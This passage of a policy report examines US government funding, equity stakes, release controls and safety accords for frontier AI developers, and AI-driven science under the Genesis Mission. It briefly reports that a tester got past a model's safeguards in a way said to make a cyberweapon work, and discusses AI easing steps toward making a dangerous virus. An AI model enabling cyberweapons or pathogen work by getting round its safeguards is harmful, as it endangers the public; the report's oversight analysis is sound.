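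*MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at almost $47 billion a year by May 2026. At that rate, the company would earn the contract's full $200 million in less than two days. The label was probably a bigger threat than the lost contract, because many large businesses that might buy Claude also work for the Pentagon.

### The Allen Institute grant

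The clearest case of federal funding for new language models is a grant to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million over five years. The foundation is providing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million, partly in hardware. Ai2 and several universities will use the grant to build open models for science, and will publish the weights, training data and code.

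The sum is too small for a frontier model. At DeepSeek's estimate of $2 per chip-hour, $152 million would rent 76 million chip-hours. If the chips were H100s running at 40% of their peak, they could perform:

(7.6 × 10⁷ hours) × (3,600 seconds) × (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations

That is three times the compute of the 2024 Llama example and about a seventh of what the planned Solstice supercomputer could do in 90 days. To reach it, Ai2 would have to spend all five years' money on one training run, with nothing left for staff. Newer chips would let Ai2 buy more compute per dollar, but they would do the same for its much richer competitors.

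Public money helps both Ai2 and Shanghai AI Laboratory build capable open models below the frontier. Ai2 trains its main Olmo models from scratch, while the Shanghai laboratory now mostly starts from private companies' work.

### Federal money and private capital

OpenAI closed a private funding round in March 2026 with $122 billion in commitments, and Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it listed on the stock market that November, according to the Associated Press. These two transactions alone total about $203 billion, roughly 250 times the combined ceiling of the four defense contracts.

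The federal government has spent much more on shares in other kinds of companies than on those contracts. The Council on Foreign Relations tracker *Washington's Growing Portfolio* counts $26.5 billion in 29 deals since January 2025.

| Money | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Four defense contracts, 2025 | Up to $800 million | Payment for work ordered |
| Science foundation's part of the Ai2 grant, 2025 | $75 million | Spread over five years |
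| Federal equity deals since January 2025 | $26.5 billion | No known stake in a frontier developer |
| OpenAI's private round, March 2026 | $122 billion | Commitments from investors |
| Anthropic's stock market listing, November 2026 | About $81 billion | Shares sold to the public |
| Alphabet's capital spending plan for 2026 | $175–185 billion | Google's parent; plan as of February |

Developers need this much capital because most spend more than they earn. Lichtenberg reports that OpenAI's internal documents project a $14 billion loss for 2026. xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. Anthropic was on course for its first profitable quarter. Private investors have so far covered the losses willingly, so a government has little opportunity to buy influence by paying for training, though a fall in the stock market could quickly change that.

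### Land and permits

The government can also give developers large sites with access to power, which are hard to find at any price. In January 2025, in his last week in office, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to find federal land for private "frontier AI data centers". President Trump revoked that order in July but kept the idea of offering federal land. His own order also speeds up environmental reviews and permitting for large data centers, generally those that add more than 100 megawatts of demand or involve at least $500 million of investment.

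The same month, the Energy Department chose four of its sites for private data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Companies would lease the land and pay for the buildings, and the department hoped to have the first centers running by the end of 2027. SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, has since announced plans for a campus at another of the department's sites, a former uranium enrichment plant near Portsmouth, Ohio. No frontier AI developer is publicly known to be training models at any of these sites yet. The biggest sites that frontier developers use, such as OpenAI's in Abilene and xAI's in Memphis, are on private land.

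A lease at the market rate isn't a subsidy, and land is a small part of a data center's cost. Saving time is worth much more. If 100,000 chips, worth $3.5 billion at Colossus's price, stay useful for five years, each month of waiting for a building or a power line costs their owner about $58 million. A permit that comes two months early could therefore be worth more to one company than the science foundation's whole contribution to Ai2. But any large data center qualifies for the faster permits, so they are more a form of help for the industry than sponsorship of frontier models.

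### Shares in hardware companies

In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, or 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each. Bloomberg Government's *US Takes Nearly 10% Intel Stake, Clinching Unorthodox Deal* (2025) describes the purchase as part of an effort to revive Intel and American chipmaking. The government paid with money it had already promised Intel. According to Manufacturing Dive, $5.7 billion came from unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories, and $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a program for defense chips.

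The Intel shares give the government a financial interest but hardly any control. BetaNews reports that the government has no seat on the board and votes with the board on most matters. It can buy another 5% at $20 a share within five years, but only if Intel's ownership of its chip manufacturing business falls below 51%. To become a shareholder, the government gave up its rights to reclaim earlier grant money and to share in the profits from it. It may now have less control than before, since grants "have strings that these stocks don't" (Fortune, 2026).

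The government's stake in Intel has done very well financially. According to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), Intel's share price had risen by nearly 400% by July 2026, which would make the stake worth more than $40 billion. Chip stocks rose generally over the same period, so the return is weak evidence of the government's skill as an investor.

Later deals have mostly been for minerals, chips and quantum computers. *Trump Administration Pivots to Buying Stakes in Critical Sectors* lists $1 billion for Anderon, a new company that IBM is setting up to make quantum chips, and $375 million for about 1% of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries. Six quantum computing companies are to get about $100 million each in return for minority stakes. Stoll's *Trump Admin Eyes Government Stakes In 7 More Companies* lists the next candidates, also hardware firms, including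 the chip designer Extropic and Multibeam, which makes chipmaking equipment. These firms had signed letters of intent, so the terms were still open.

IBM trains its own AI models, but the government's money is going into Anderon. None of the other companies develops frontier models either. The United States has therefore moved closer to China's position at the end of 2024, when the Chinese state owned large parts of the chip industry but very little of the companies that trained the leading models.

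A small federal stake in a private developer could go unnoticed for some time. Fortune points out that private companies in the government's portfolio, such as the magnet maker Vulcan Elements, do not report the government's stake to the securities regulator, and that federal budget rules handle share purchases badly. Anthropic has had to disclose its large shareholders since it went public, so a big federal stake there would be hard to hide.

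A small stake can also carry special rights, as the one in ByteDance's subsidiary does. In June 2025 the US government took a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets the president veto decisions such as moving the company's headquarters. No AI developer is publicly known to have accepted a similar arrangement.

### A federal stake in OpenAI?

On June 5, 2026, Trump said the government might take direct stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. He told reporters he wanted to make the public partners in the AI revolution. Three days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a bill with a similar aim, though he and Trump wanted very different terms.

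Sanders's bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on the largest AI companies. A public fund would hold the shares, vote them, appoint board members and pay dividends to Americans. According to Tom's Hardware, his office valued the fund at $7 trillion and expected it to pay every American $1,000 a year. Paying that to about 340 million people would cost $340 billion a year, or 5% of the fund. For a 50% tax to raise $7 trillion, the companies would have to be worth $14 trillion in total, so the bill would presumably have to cover giants such as Alphabet as well as the start-ups.

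Trump preferred voluntary stakes, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). He endorsed part of Sanders's idea hours after David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, attacked the plan and warned of a "corporate-government fusion".

OpenAI had promoted public ownership before either of them did so openly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pitched the idea privately to officials, and in April he proposed a national wealth fund. At the start of July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI would give the government 5% of its shares if the other leading American developers did the same, and that a shared fund would hold them all. According to The Decoder, the fund is modeled on Alaska's Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a dividend. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, its contribution would be worth about $43 billion.

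Altman reportedly discussed the proposal directly with Trump and the commerce secretary, but a person familiar with the talks told Axios they were very preliminary. Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign of joining. The CHIPS Act gave the government a legal route to the Intel stake, but no equivalent law covers AI developers, so Congress would probably have to pass one. No agreement had become public by early December.

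Lichtenberg calls a government stake in companies that lose this much money "a bailout in a blazer". That criticism would fit a purchase of new shares, but it does not fit OpenAI's offer well, because the company would get no cash for the shares it gave away. Investors who spoke to Axios were more inclined to see the offer as a publicity stunt or an attempt to win favor with the administration. CFR's podcast discussion *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* raises government contracts as one possible motive. Those contracts pay so little that OpenAI seems more likely to want permission to release models on time.

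If OpenAI gave the US government a 5% stake, the government would become a direct sponsor without spending anything. Chinese state investors together hold about the same share of DeepSeek, but they paid billions of dollars for it.

### Early access to new models

Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity on June 2, 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model showed an alarming ability to find and exploit flaws in software. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs agencies led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified test of a model's hacking ability. The NSA's director then decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model".

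The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The 30 days come before the release to partners, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on the time between the release to partners and public release.

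The rejected May draft would have given the government 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed order makes participation voluntary and states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license for new models. Just Security argues that the administration would have needed authority from an existing statute or a new law to impose one lawfully.

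The order was the first of four steps the government took between June and September. Only the export-control letter to Anthropic legally bound a developer.

| Step | Dates in 2026 | Effect | Binding on the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order on early access | June 2 | Up to 30 days of government access before partners get a model | No |
| Commerce letter to Anthropic | June 12 to July 1 | Two models withdrawn worldwide | Yes |
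| Request to OpenAI | June 26 to July 8 | GPT-5.6 limited to selected partners | No |
| White House accord | From September 29 | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | No |

### The letter to Anthropic

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those it employed. Anthropic cannot reliably tell which of its users are American, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

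Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the department most likely relied on its export rules. Under those rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The department can also send a company a letter that immediately imposes a license requirement, without the usual public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never before to control access to an AI model.

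Whether the rules cover an AI model depends on what Anthropic would be exporting. The model's weights are technology in the ordinary sense, but they stay on the company's servers, so a rule about weights would affect foreign employees, not customers. The model's answers might count if they contain the information needed to build a controlled cyberweapon, but that argument covers only dangerous answers, and the letter banned all use by foreigners. The government has not traditionally treated remote use of American software as an export, so the House passed a bill in January to extend the rules to remote access. According to Harvard Law Review, another difficulty is that the department's own guidance does not treat possible access to information that doesn't exist yet as a release of it.

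The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and the company refused. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a narrow weakness and used it to reveal a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. No outsider has enough technical evidence to settle this. But the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, which is hard to explain if the ability itself was the problem.

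Both models returned on July 1. At its May pace, Anthropic would bring in about $2.4 billion in revenue over 19 days, but it lost only part of that because customers could still use its older models.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but first released it only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said the government had requested it. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, quotes OpenAI's objection that such a process should not "become the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8.

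No law stopped OpenAI from going ahead, so its agreement was legally voluntary. But the company could reasonably expect a refusal to harm it, because Anthropic's two best models were still offline over a dispute that, according to the government, began when Anthropic refused a request. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes this argument and calls the result a licensing system that is voluntary in name only.

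The administration reportedly finished its framework for early access in August. It had not published the framework by October 13, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. A developer that wants to release a model without trouble has to ask officials what they expect, and its competitors cannot see their answer.

### The September accord

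On September 29, Trump signed a safety accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They set no dates until they met the administration's AI task force on December 3, a meeting also reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

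By December 31, each company must form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) also reports a January date for board reviews. According to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and companies face no penalty for missing a date.

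The auditors are due a month before the standards for the controls they will presumably check, which is an odd order. Each company will also choose its own auditor. Listed companies choose their financial auditors too, but the law sets the standards for those audits, and a federal board can punish auditors who ignore them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. Until it does, the accord's force comes mainly from publicity and from companies' fear of what the government might do otherwise.

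### Ordinary policy or a growing hold?

All of this can be read as ordinary procurement and security policy. The Pentagon buys software from many companies and drops suppliers whose terms it dislikes. In 2024, under Biden, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release. The equity stakes are mainly a response to fragile supply chains. CFR notes that the government bought stakes in more mineral companies after China restricted exports of rare earths in April and October 2025, and that nine of the first 16 deals in its tracker were for critical minerals. The Center for American Progress, a harsh critic of the release controls, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

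Critics on the left and the right say the government is gaining power over private firms. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse than formal licensing because companies cannot trace or dispute decisions. Saif Khan, a technology adviser under Biden, told Politico it was "almost vibes-based" (quoted in PYMNTS). The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, worries about what officials could ask for in return for approval. A developer that cannot earn money from a new model until the White House agrees might accept demands about what the model may say. There is no public evidence of such a demand so far.

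The first reading better fits the evidence on money and ownership, because the contracts are small, the developers have plenty of other capital, and the government's shares are in hardware companies. The critics are more convincing about model releases. An ordinary security policy would have a published threshold that applied equally to models with similar abilities, and a way to appeal. In June the government used a strong legal power against one company on disputed evidence, and a competitor then held back its own product without a legal order. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued days before the letter that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, but on the basis of outside assessments and with protection against favoritism. Congress would have to write those protections, and it has not done so.

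Federal stakes in developers would make the problem worse. The government currently gains nothing financially when an official delays a model. If it owned 5% of OpenAI but no other developer, each delay for Anthropic or Google could raise the value of its shares. Altman's plan for every leading developer to contribute the same percentage would reduce this conflict of interest, but it would give the government a reason to approve all their models sooner than it should.

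## Have these programs made science faster?

AI has sped up particular steps in several public laboratories, but there is no good evidence yet that either country's program has sped up science as a whole. The best-measured Genesis result comes from a plant laboratory at Oak Ridge, where AI cut image analysis from about 12 hours to minutes, though the experiment still took 40 days. Most Genesis projects are too new to have results, because the Department of Energy selected the first challenge teams only in July 2026 and even the shortest projects run for nine months.

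### What doubling would mean

The aim of doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade comes from the launch announcement, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Historic Genesis Mission to Drive AI-Powered Scientific Revolution*. The official text of the executive order, the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), contains no such target. Doubling in ten years requires annual growth of:

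2^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 0.072, or 7.2%

Doubling research productivity within a decade would, by one common measure, reverse a long decline. In 2020 the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared US productivity growth with the number of researchers and found that each researcher's contribution had fallen by more than 5% a year since the 1930s. At that rate, it would fall to about 60% of its present level in another decade, so doubling it would mean reaching more than three times the level on that trend.

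The target also covers far more research than the Energy Department controls. In June Gil applied it to America's whole "trillion-dollar-a-year R&D engine", according to ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). The department's Office of Science spends about $8.4 billion a year, so even if Genesis doubled the output of everything the office funds, the national total would rise by less than 1%. The target therefore depends on companies and universities adopting the tools. If it is met, it may be impossible to tell how much Genesis contributed, since private AI could double research productivity by 2035 with little help from the program.

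Officials could measure progress in several ways, each with an obvious weakness.

| Measure | What it captures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and citations | Volume of work and attention to it | AI makes papers easier to write |
| Patents | Inventions that seem worth protecting | Misses most basic science |
| Time per experiment | Speed of a particular task | The task may not be what holds up the research |
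| Cost per result | Efficiency | Results differ greatly in value |
| Productivity growth | Effect on the economy | Long delays and many other causes |

More than 400 people from universities, philanthropies and government discussed the problem at a summit in February 2026. The Department of Energy's *Summaries of Participant Breakout Sessions* (2026) reports strong agreement that paper and citation counts are poor measures of productivity. Participants preferred to measure impact, such as new technology in practical use or progress on the national challenges. But they also estimated that a discovery usually takes around 20 years to have an impact. On that estimate, most of the impact of research from the program's first decade would appear after that decade ended. Time or cost per confirmed result is a narrower measure, but the department could start using it now.

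The department does not appear to have published a baseline for any of these measures. In October it launched an initiative in metascience, the study of how research works, to support the doubling goal, and this could eventually produce a baseline (Department of Energy, *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science*, 2026). The headline achievements in its anniversary fact sheet, *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), are inputs: 369 participating institutions, 20 federal agencies, and the Lux supercomputer, which is now running. The department should establish a baseline soon, because once most laboratories use AI, it will be hard to find laboratories without it for comparison.

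*Science A New Golden Age* (2026), from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, defines success more loosely, as researchers in ten years being able to pursue vital questions they could not pursue before. This is a sensible ambition, but nobody can calculate an annual rate from it.

The answer could also depend on the choice of baseline. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued at the launch that research output had withered since the 1990s and that new drug approvals had "flatlined or declined", according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Powered Genesis Mission for Scientific Research*. But the US drug regulator approved 50 new drugs in 2024, more than in almost any year of the 1990s. Approvals have fallen steeply only relative to research spending.

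### Forty days in a plant laboratory

A self-driving laboratory uses robots to run experiments and software to analyze the results and choose what to try next. Oak Ridge's Advanced Plant Phenotyping Laboratory automates part of this process. A conveyor carries trays of plants along a 700-foot track, day and night, past five stations that photograph them in visible light, infrared and other wavelengths. People still choose the experiments and look after the plants.

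*Exploring the Genesis Platform Capabilities to Accelerate Scientific Discovery in OPAL* (Rosendo, Souza and colleagues at Oak Ridge, 2026) describes a 40-day trial of 360 pennycress plants in soil with different amounts of nickel. Biologists wanted to know which genetic varieties keep growing in high-nickel soil.

Every hour, software sends the newest photographs to the Frontier supercomputer. An image model separates each plant from its background, and other programs calculate traits such as leaf area and color. The results go into a shared database. A biologist can type a question, and a language model writes a short program to answer it from the database. The biologist gets both the answer and the code, so anyone can check the calculation.

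The software answers most questions in 3 to 10 seconds. If it hasn't processed the relevant photographs, a request covering eight plants takes about five minutes, or up to two hours when Frontier is busy. The image model takes about ten seconds per photograph, so nearly all of a long wait is time in the queue.

Before this system, a scientist spent about two hours a day for six days analyzing a campaign's images, and had results only after the campaign was over. Rosendo and colleagues estimate that the new system is about 600 times faster and extracts about 100 times as many traits. Twelve hours divided by 600 is 72 seconds. But if the six days of analysis used to follow the 40 days of growing, the time from planting to answer fell only from 46 days to 40:

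46 ÷ 40 = 1.15

Making the analysis 600 times faster made the whole experiment about 15% faster. Even with instant analysis, the gain would still be about 15%, because the plants would still take 40 days to grow.

Getting answers while the experiment is still running may be more valuable than getting them six days sooner. On May 3 the system found that the leaf area of five plants had dropped by more than 30% within the day and suggested checking their water. Technicians watered them, and by the next morning four of the five had recovered. Under the old workflow, the scientists might have discovered the problem weeks later and mistaken its effects for nickel damage.

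Faster analysis could also let biologists run larger trials. The conveyor can handle up to 10,400 plants in a campaign if they are small enough to share trays. A scientist could hardly measure that many by hand, but the software could do so without making the trial longer.

The system's biological judgment is less impressive than its speed. In one example, a biologist asked for the five plants with the greatest leaf area. The calculation may have been right, but the language model then called the top plant's variety a promising candidate for nickel-rich soil because the plant was "well above the control plants". Two plants grown without added nickel were in the same top five, with leaf areas less than 3% smaller. Supporting the model's claim would require comparing many plants of one variety at different nickel doses.

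The team measured its own system, and its manual baseline is a rough estimate for one kind of campaign. The biologists also expect the system to at least double their productivity when analysis is the main constraint, but people judge their own speed poorly. In a 2025 trial by the AI evaluator METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but there is little reason to think people have become better at judging how much time they save.

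It is also unclear how much Genesis contributed to the gain. The program provided a place to run the agent, a catalog for the image model and access to language models. The plant laboratory built the image model and the trait software, which do most of the analysis, and the hourly processing doesn't use a language model. The paper compares the new system with manual analysis, not with an automated system built without Genesis. The program's most plausible contribution is that the next laboratory will have less to build.

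### Other claimed results

Berkeley's Advanced Light Source, an accelerator that produces X-rays, had a similar result shortly before Genesis began. Thorsten Hellert and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language-model agent could prepare an experiment there about 100 times faster than an expert writing the control scripts. The experiment itself still took as long as usual to run.

China's closest counterpart is the scientific-computing agent on the National Supercomputing Internet, which reportedly reduces a day's work to about an hour. The published results for Shanghai AI Laboratory's Intern models are mostly test scores, which measure how well a model answers scientific questions but not whether laboratories using it make discoveries sooner.

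An older case shows how much a claimed speedup depends on the comparison. In 2023 a robot chemist at the University of Science and Technology of China, which belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, found a good catalyst made from Martian meteorites in less than two months. Its developers said a human would have needed 2,000 years. That figure assumes the human would test more than three million recipes one at a time. No chemist would do that, and neither did the robot, which tested a few hundred and used a model to predict the rest.

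The same year, Berkeley's A-Lab reported that its robots had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. The robots had worked fast, but outside chemists who reexamined the data argued that none of the compounds was new. They said the software had misidentified most of them and other researchers had already made the rest.

| Task | Comparison | Claimed gain | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant images, Oak Ridge, 2026 | Analysis by hand | About 600 times faster | The team that built it |
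| Preparing an accelerator experiment, Berkeley, 2025 | Expert writing scripts | About 100 times faster | The team that built it |
| Routine scientific calculations, China's supercomputing network, 2025 | The same work without the agent | A day cut to about an hour | Chinese Academy of Sciences announcement |
| Catalyst search, University of Science and Technology of China, 2023 | Testing every recipe by hand | 2,000 years cut to under two months | Journal reviewers; the 2,000 years is an estimate |
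| New compounds, Berkeley's A-Lab, 2023 | None | 41 compounds in 17 days | Outside chemists, who disputed that they were new |

### Targets for later

Announcements about Genesis often put results like these next to targets. The goal of making grid decisions 20 to 100 times faster is a target, and so are these others, which IFP collected from the department's challenge descriptions:

- build nuclear reactors at least twice as fast and halve their operating costs
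- halve the time that staff at hazardous nuclear sites spend on planning and documents
- cut the response time to a nuclear or radiological threat from days to hours

The department also hopes the GridFM 2.0 project will simulate up to a billion power-grid scenarios in 24 hours. If it succeeds, engineers could examine many more combinations of storms, failures and new power plants than they can now.

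However, faster simulation might shorten the total wait for a new power project only a little, even if the department meets its target for decisions. A typical American power project that opened in 2023 had asked to connect to the grid almost five years earlier. Studies of its effect on the grid took up part of that time, but so did permits, equipment orders and construction.

### Where the time goes

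Summit participants expected physical experiments to keep limiting the pace of research even if AI worked perfectly, since AI cannot speed up a clinical trial or the manufacture of a new material. They described a shortage of clean, well-labeled data as the biggest current barrier to using AI. At Oak Ridge, the language model needed a guide to the database and to biologists' vocabulary, such as which color measurement corresponds to "greenness", before it could write useful code.

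Funding and approval are slow too. The summit participants estimated that researchers can spend one or two years securing a grant. Universities, companies and laboratories then have to negotiate who owns the results. Genesis took eight months from the president's signature to its first challenge selections, which is fast for a federal research program but long enough for five plant trials.

Confirming a result may take the longest. Karthik Duraisamy, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan who attended the summit, argues in *Some insights from the Genesis Mission University Summit 02/18* (Duraisamy, 2026) that the real challenge is trust. He says engineers need to know how wrong a model could be and where it stops working, and that establishing this properly takes years. He also criticizes the habit of training a model on 80% of a dataset, testing it on the other 20% and treating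 a high score as a discovery, and wants teams to test new hypotheses instead. A reactor regulator would probably agree with him, so even if AI could design a reactor in a week, the delay may just move to the safety review.

The remaining constraint is staff, who are needed to repair robots, label data and judge whether surprising results make sense. The FASST outline called for about 2,000 new staff, but Genesis has not yet received its extra money. In October the department announced $30 million over three years for four robotics testbeds. Each would get $2.5 million a year, which would pay for equipment and a small team but not for a large new laboratory.

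### More papers on fewer topics

Studies of published research give a broader picture than single laboratories. The largest, which Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans published in Nature in 2026, covers 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. The researchers trained a language model to recognize papers that used AI, then compared the careers of scientists who used AI with the careers of those who didn't.

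Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received almost five times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects about 1.4 years earlier. But papers that used AI covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics than an equal number of other papers, measured on a mathematical map that places similar papers close together. Scientists who built on papers that used AI engaged with one another's work 22% less.

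The narrowing probably occurs because AI works best where data is plentiful, which draws scientists toward established questions. The career benefits are harder to interpret, because ambitious, well-funded scientists may have adopted AI first and would have published more anyway. Most of the papers also predate today's language models, which can help with almost any topic and might have a different effect.

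Most evidence on language models concerns writing. In a 2025 paper in Science, Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues analyzed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review). After scientists began writing with language models, they posted roughly 35–60% more papers, depending on the preprint archive. Polished, complex writing had been a sign of good work, but among papers written with AI it became a sign of weaker work. If Genesis measured its progress by counting papers, much of the gain could come from faster writing.

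A 2024 paper that many economists cited as the best evidence that AI speeds up research turned out to be unreliable. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* claimed that an AI tool had increased a company's discovery of new materials by 44%. In May 2025, MIT, where the author had been a doctoral student, announced that it had no confidence in the data.

Randomized trials would provide stronger evidence. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) calls for trials that randomly assign different stages of research to AI or to people and track productivity, quality and intellectual diversity. More simply, the Energy Department could follow the teams that narrowly won or narrowly lost its March competition, which drew more than 5,000 submissions, since the two groups should be similar in quality. This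 would measure the effect of a Genesis award, including its money, and not of AI alone.

Genesis could further narrow the range of topics scientists study, because it funds only work that uses AI, but it could widen that range if the laboratories use their instruments to collect data on neglected questions. The department will not know which is happening unless it tracks the range of topics as well as the number of results.

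### Private discoveries and public data

The most striking scientific results of 2026 have come from private developers' general models. On November 20, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No Genesis or Chinese state project has announced a result of comparable importance.

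Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof without any physical experiments. Progress is slower when researchers have to run experiments. In November, OpenAI showed that its general models, with help from specialized biology models, could design proteins that attach to chosen targets. About 11% of the designs worked, according to UA.News. That is a good success rate for protein design, but a laboratory still had to make and test all the designs to find out which ones worked.

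Private models also benefit from public science. Brookhaven National Laboratory started the protein structure collection that became the Protein Data Bank, which Google DeepMind used to train its Nobel Prize-winning model AlphaFold. A company would have had little reason to spend decades collecting that data and then give it away. National laboratories can still collect and share data in fields such as particle physics and nuclear materials, where they own most of the instruments.

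As Stevens argued for FASST, they can also do work that the market neglects, such as predicting how old radioactive waste will behave. In these areas, a modest public model could add more to science than another general model that competes with Claude. Public money is harder to justify where investors are already active. IFP notes that start-ups such as Lila Sciences and Periodic Labs have raised large sums for self-driving laboratories, so it wants the department to choose areas these companies neglect. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's automated system for microbes that live without oxygen seems a good example of work in such an area.

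### Are these the right challenges?

The Institute for Progress supports Genesis but thinks it has too many goals. Its analysts note that Genesis had 26, while the Manhattan Project, the administration's favorite comparison, had one. They recommend a handful of challenges with outcomes the public can understand, such as a specific cut in electricity prices. They favor challenges in basic science, classified research and areas that need national coordination, like the grid. They also want the department to decide whether to prioritize solving the challenges or building a platform for all scientists, because the two may need different designs.

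The department has since done the opposite and expanded the list to 33 challenges. This is defensible because nobody knows which fields AI will help most, and small first awards let the department try many before it commits much money. Other agencies also brought their own research problems when they joined. But a long list makes it easy to publicize whichever projects succeed, and IFP found that most of the original challenges came from research the laboratories were already doing, so some would have made progress without Genesis.

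*The Industrialization of Research* (2026), a critical essay on AI-driven science, argues that national security and industrial competitiveness shape Genesis's priorities more than the interests of the scientific community do. This is true of the challenges on weapons, minerals and manufacturing, but less so of those on particle physics and cosmology. The basic-science challenges are also the hardest to defend by IFP's standard, because no one can promise Congress a percentage improvement in understanding.

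## What safety rules apply inside these programs?

The Genesis Mission has strict rules about who may use its platform and how they must protect its data. Its main public documents do not require anyone to test models for dangerous capabilities or report accidents involving AI, and they set no general limit on what AI agents may do on their own. In China, general laws on biosafety and research ethics cover the public institutes, but no publicly known rule requires recipients of state AI funding to test for dangerous capabilities.

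### What the Genesis order requires

The order, published in the Federal Register, requires the energy secretary to run the platform according to federal rules on classified information, cybersecurity and supplier security. Outside partners must also comply with privacy and export-control law, and the department must apply "the highest standards of vetting" to users.

These rules mainly protect against theft and espionage. They would do much less to prevent a vetted scientist from misusing a model or an AI agent from making a dangerous mistake during authorized work. The order's review of robotic laboratories, which must cover the "technical and operational standards" they need, is the closest it comes to a laboratory safety rule. The annual report to the President does not have to mention failed safety tests or accidents.

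The laboratories still have to follow older rules. Work with the most dangerous pathogens needs federal registration, and a nuclear facility needs an approved safety analysis. But those rules control materials, buildings and people, and were not written for software that chooses the next experiment.

### Have later documents filled the gaps?

The safety rules inside these programs are only partly public. In March 2026, four months after the order, the Department of Energy said in slides that an expert group was still "devising" the plan for cybersecurity and user vetting. On a later web page, the department invited teams to register their own agents and models on the platform, but the documents on how the platform manages these contributions were still "upcoming", so outsiders cannot see what checks an agent must pass.

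The most specific promises are in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, which describes the original 26 challenges.

| Missing from the order | What the department has since promised | What is still not public |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Safety and evaluation groups in the model consortium; red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) for two nuclear challenges | Thresholds and results |
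| Limits on agents | Human approval or oversight in several challenges, mostly nuclear | A rule for the whole platform |
| Incident reports | Audit logs for some nuclear facilities | Any duty to report an incident outside the laboratory |

Nearly all these safeguards are for nuclear work, whose dangers the department has managed for 80 years. The public descriptions of the biotechnology and autonomous laboratory challenges, which pose a newer danger, mention none of them. The department may well have internal rules for both.

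### Biology

Making a dangerous virus requires a design, the DNA, laboratory skill and many rounds of testing. The difficulty of each step has protected the public. A platform like Genesis could make several of these steps easier at once. A language model can plan the work and explain why an experiment failed, a biological model can propose new genetic sequences, and a robot can handle the materials. The results then improve the next design.

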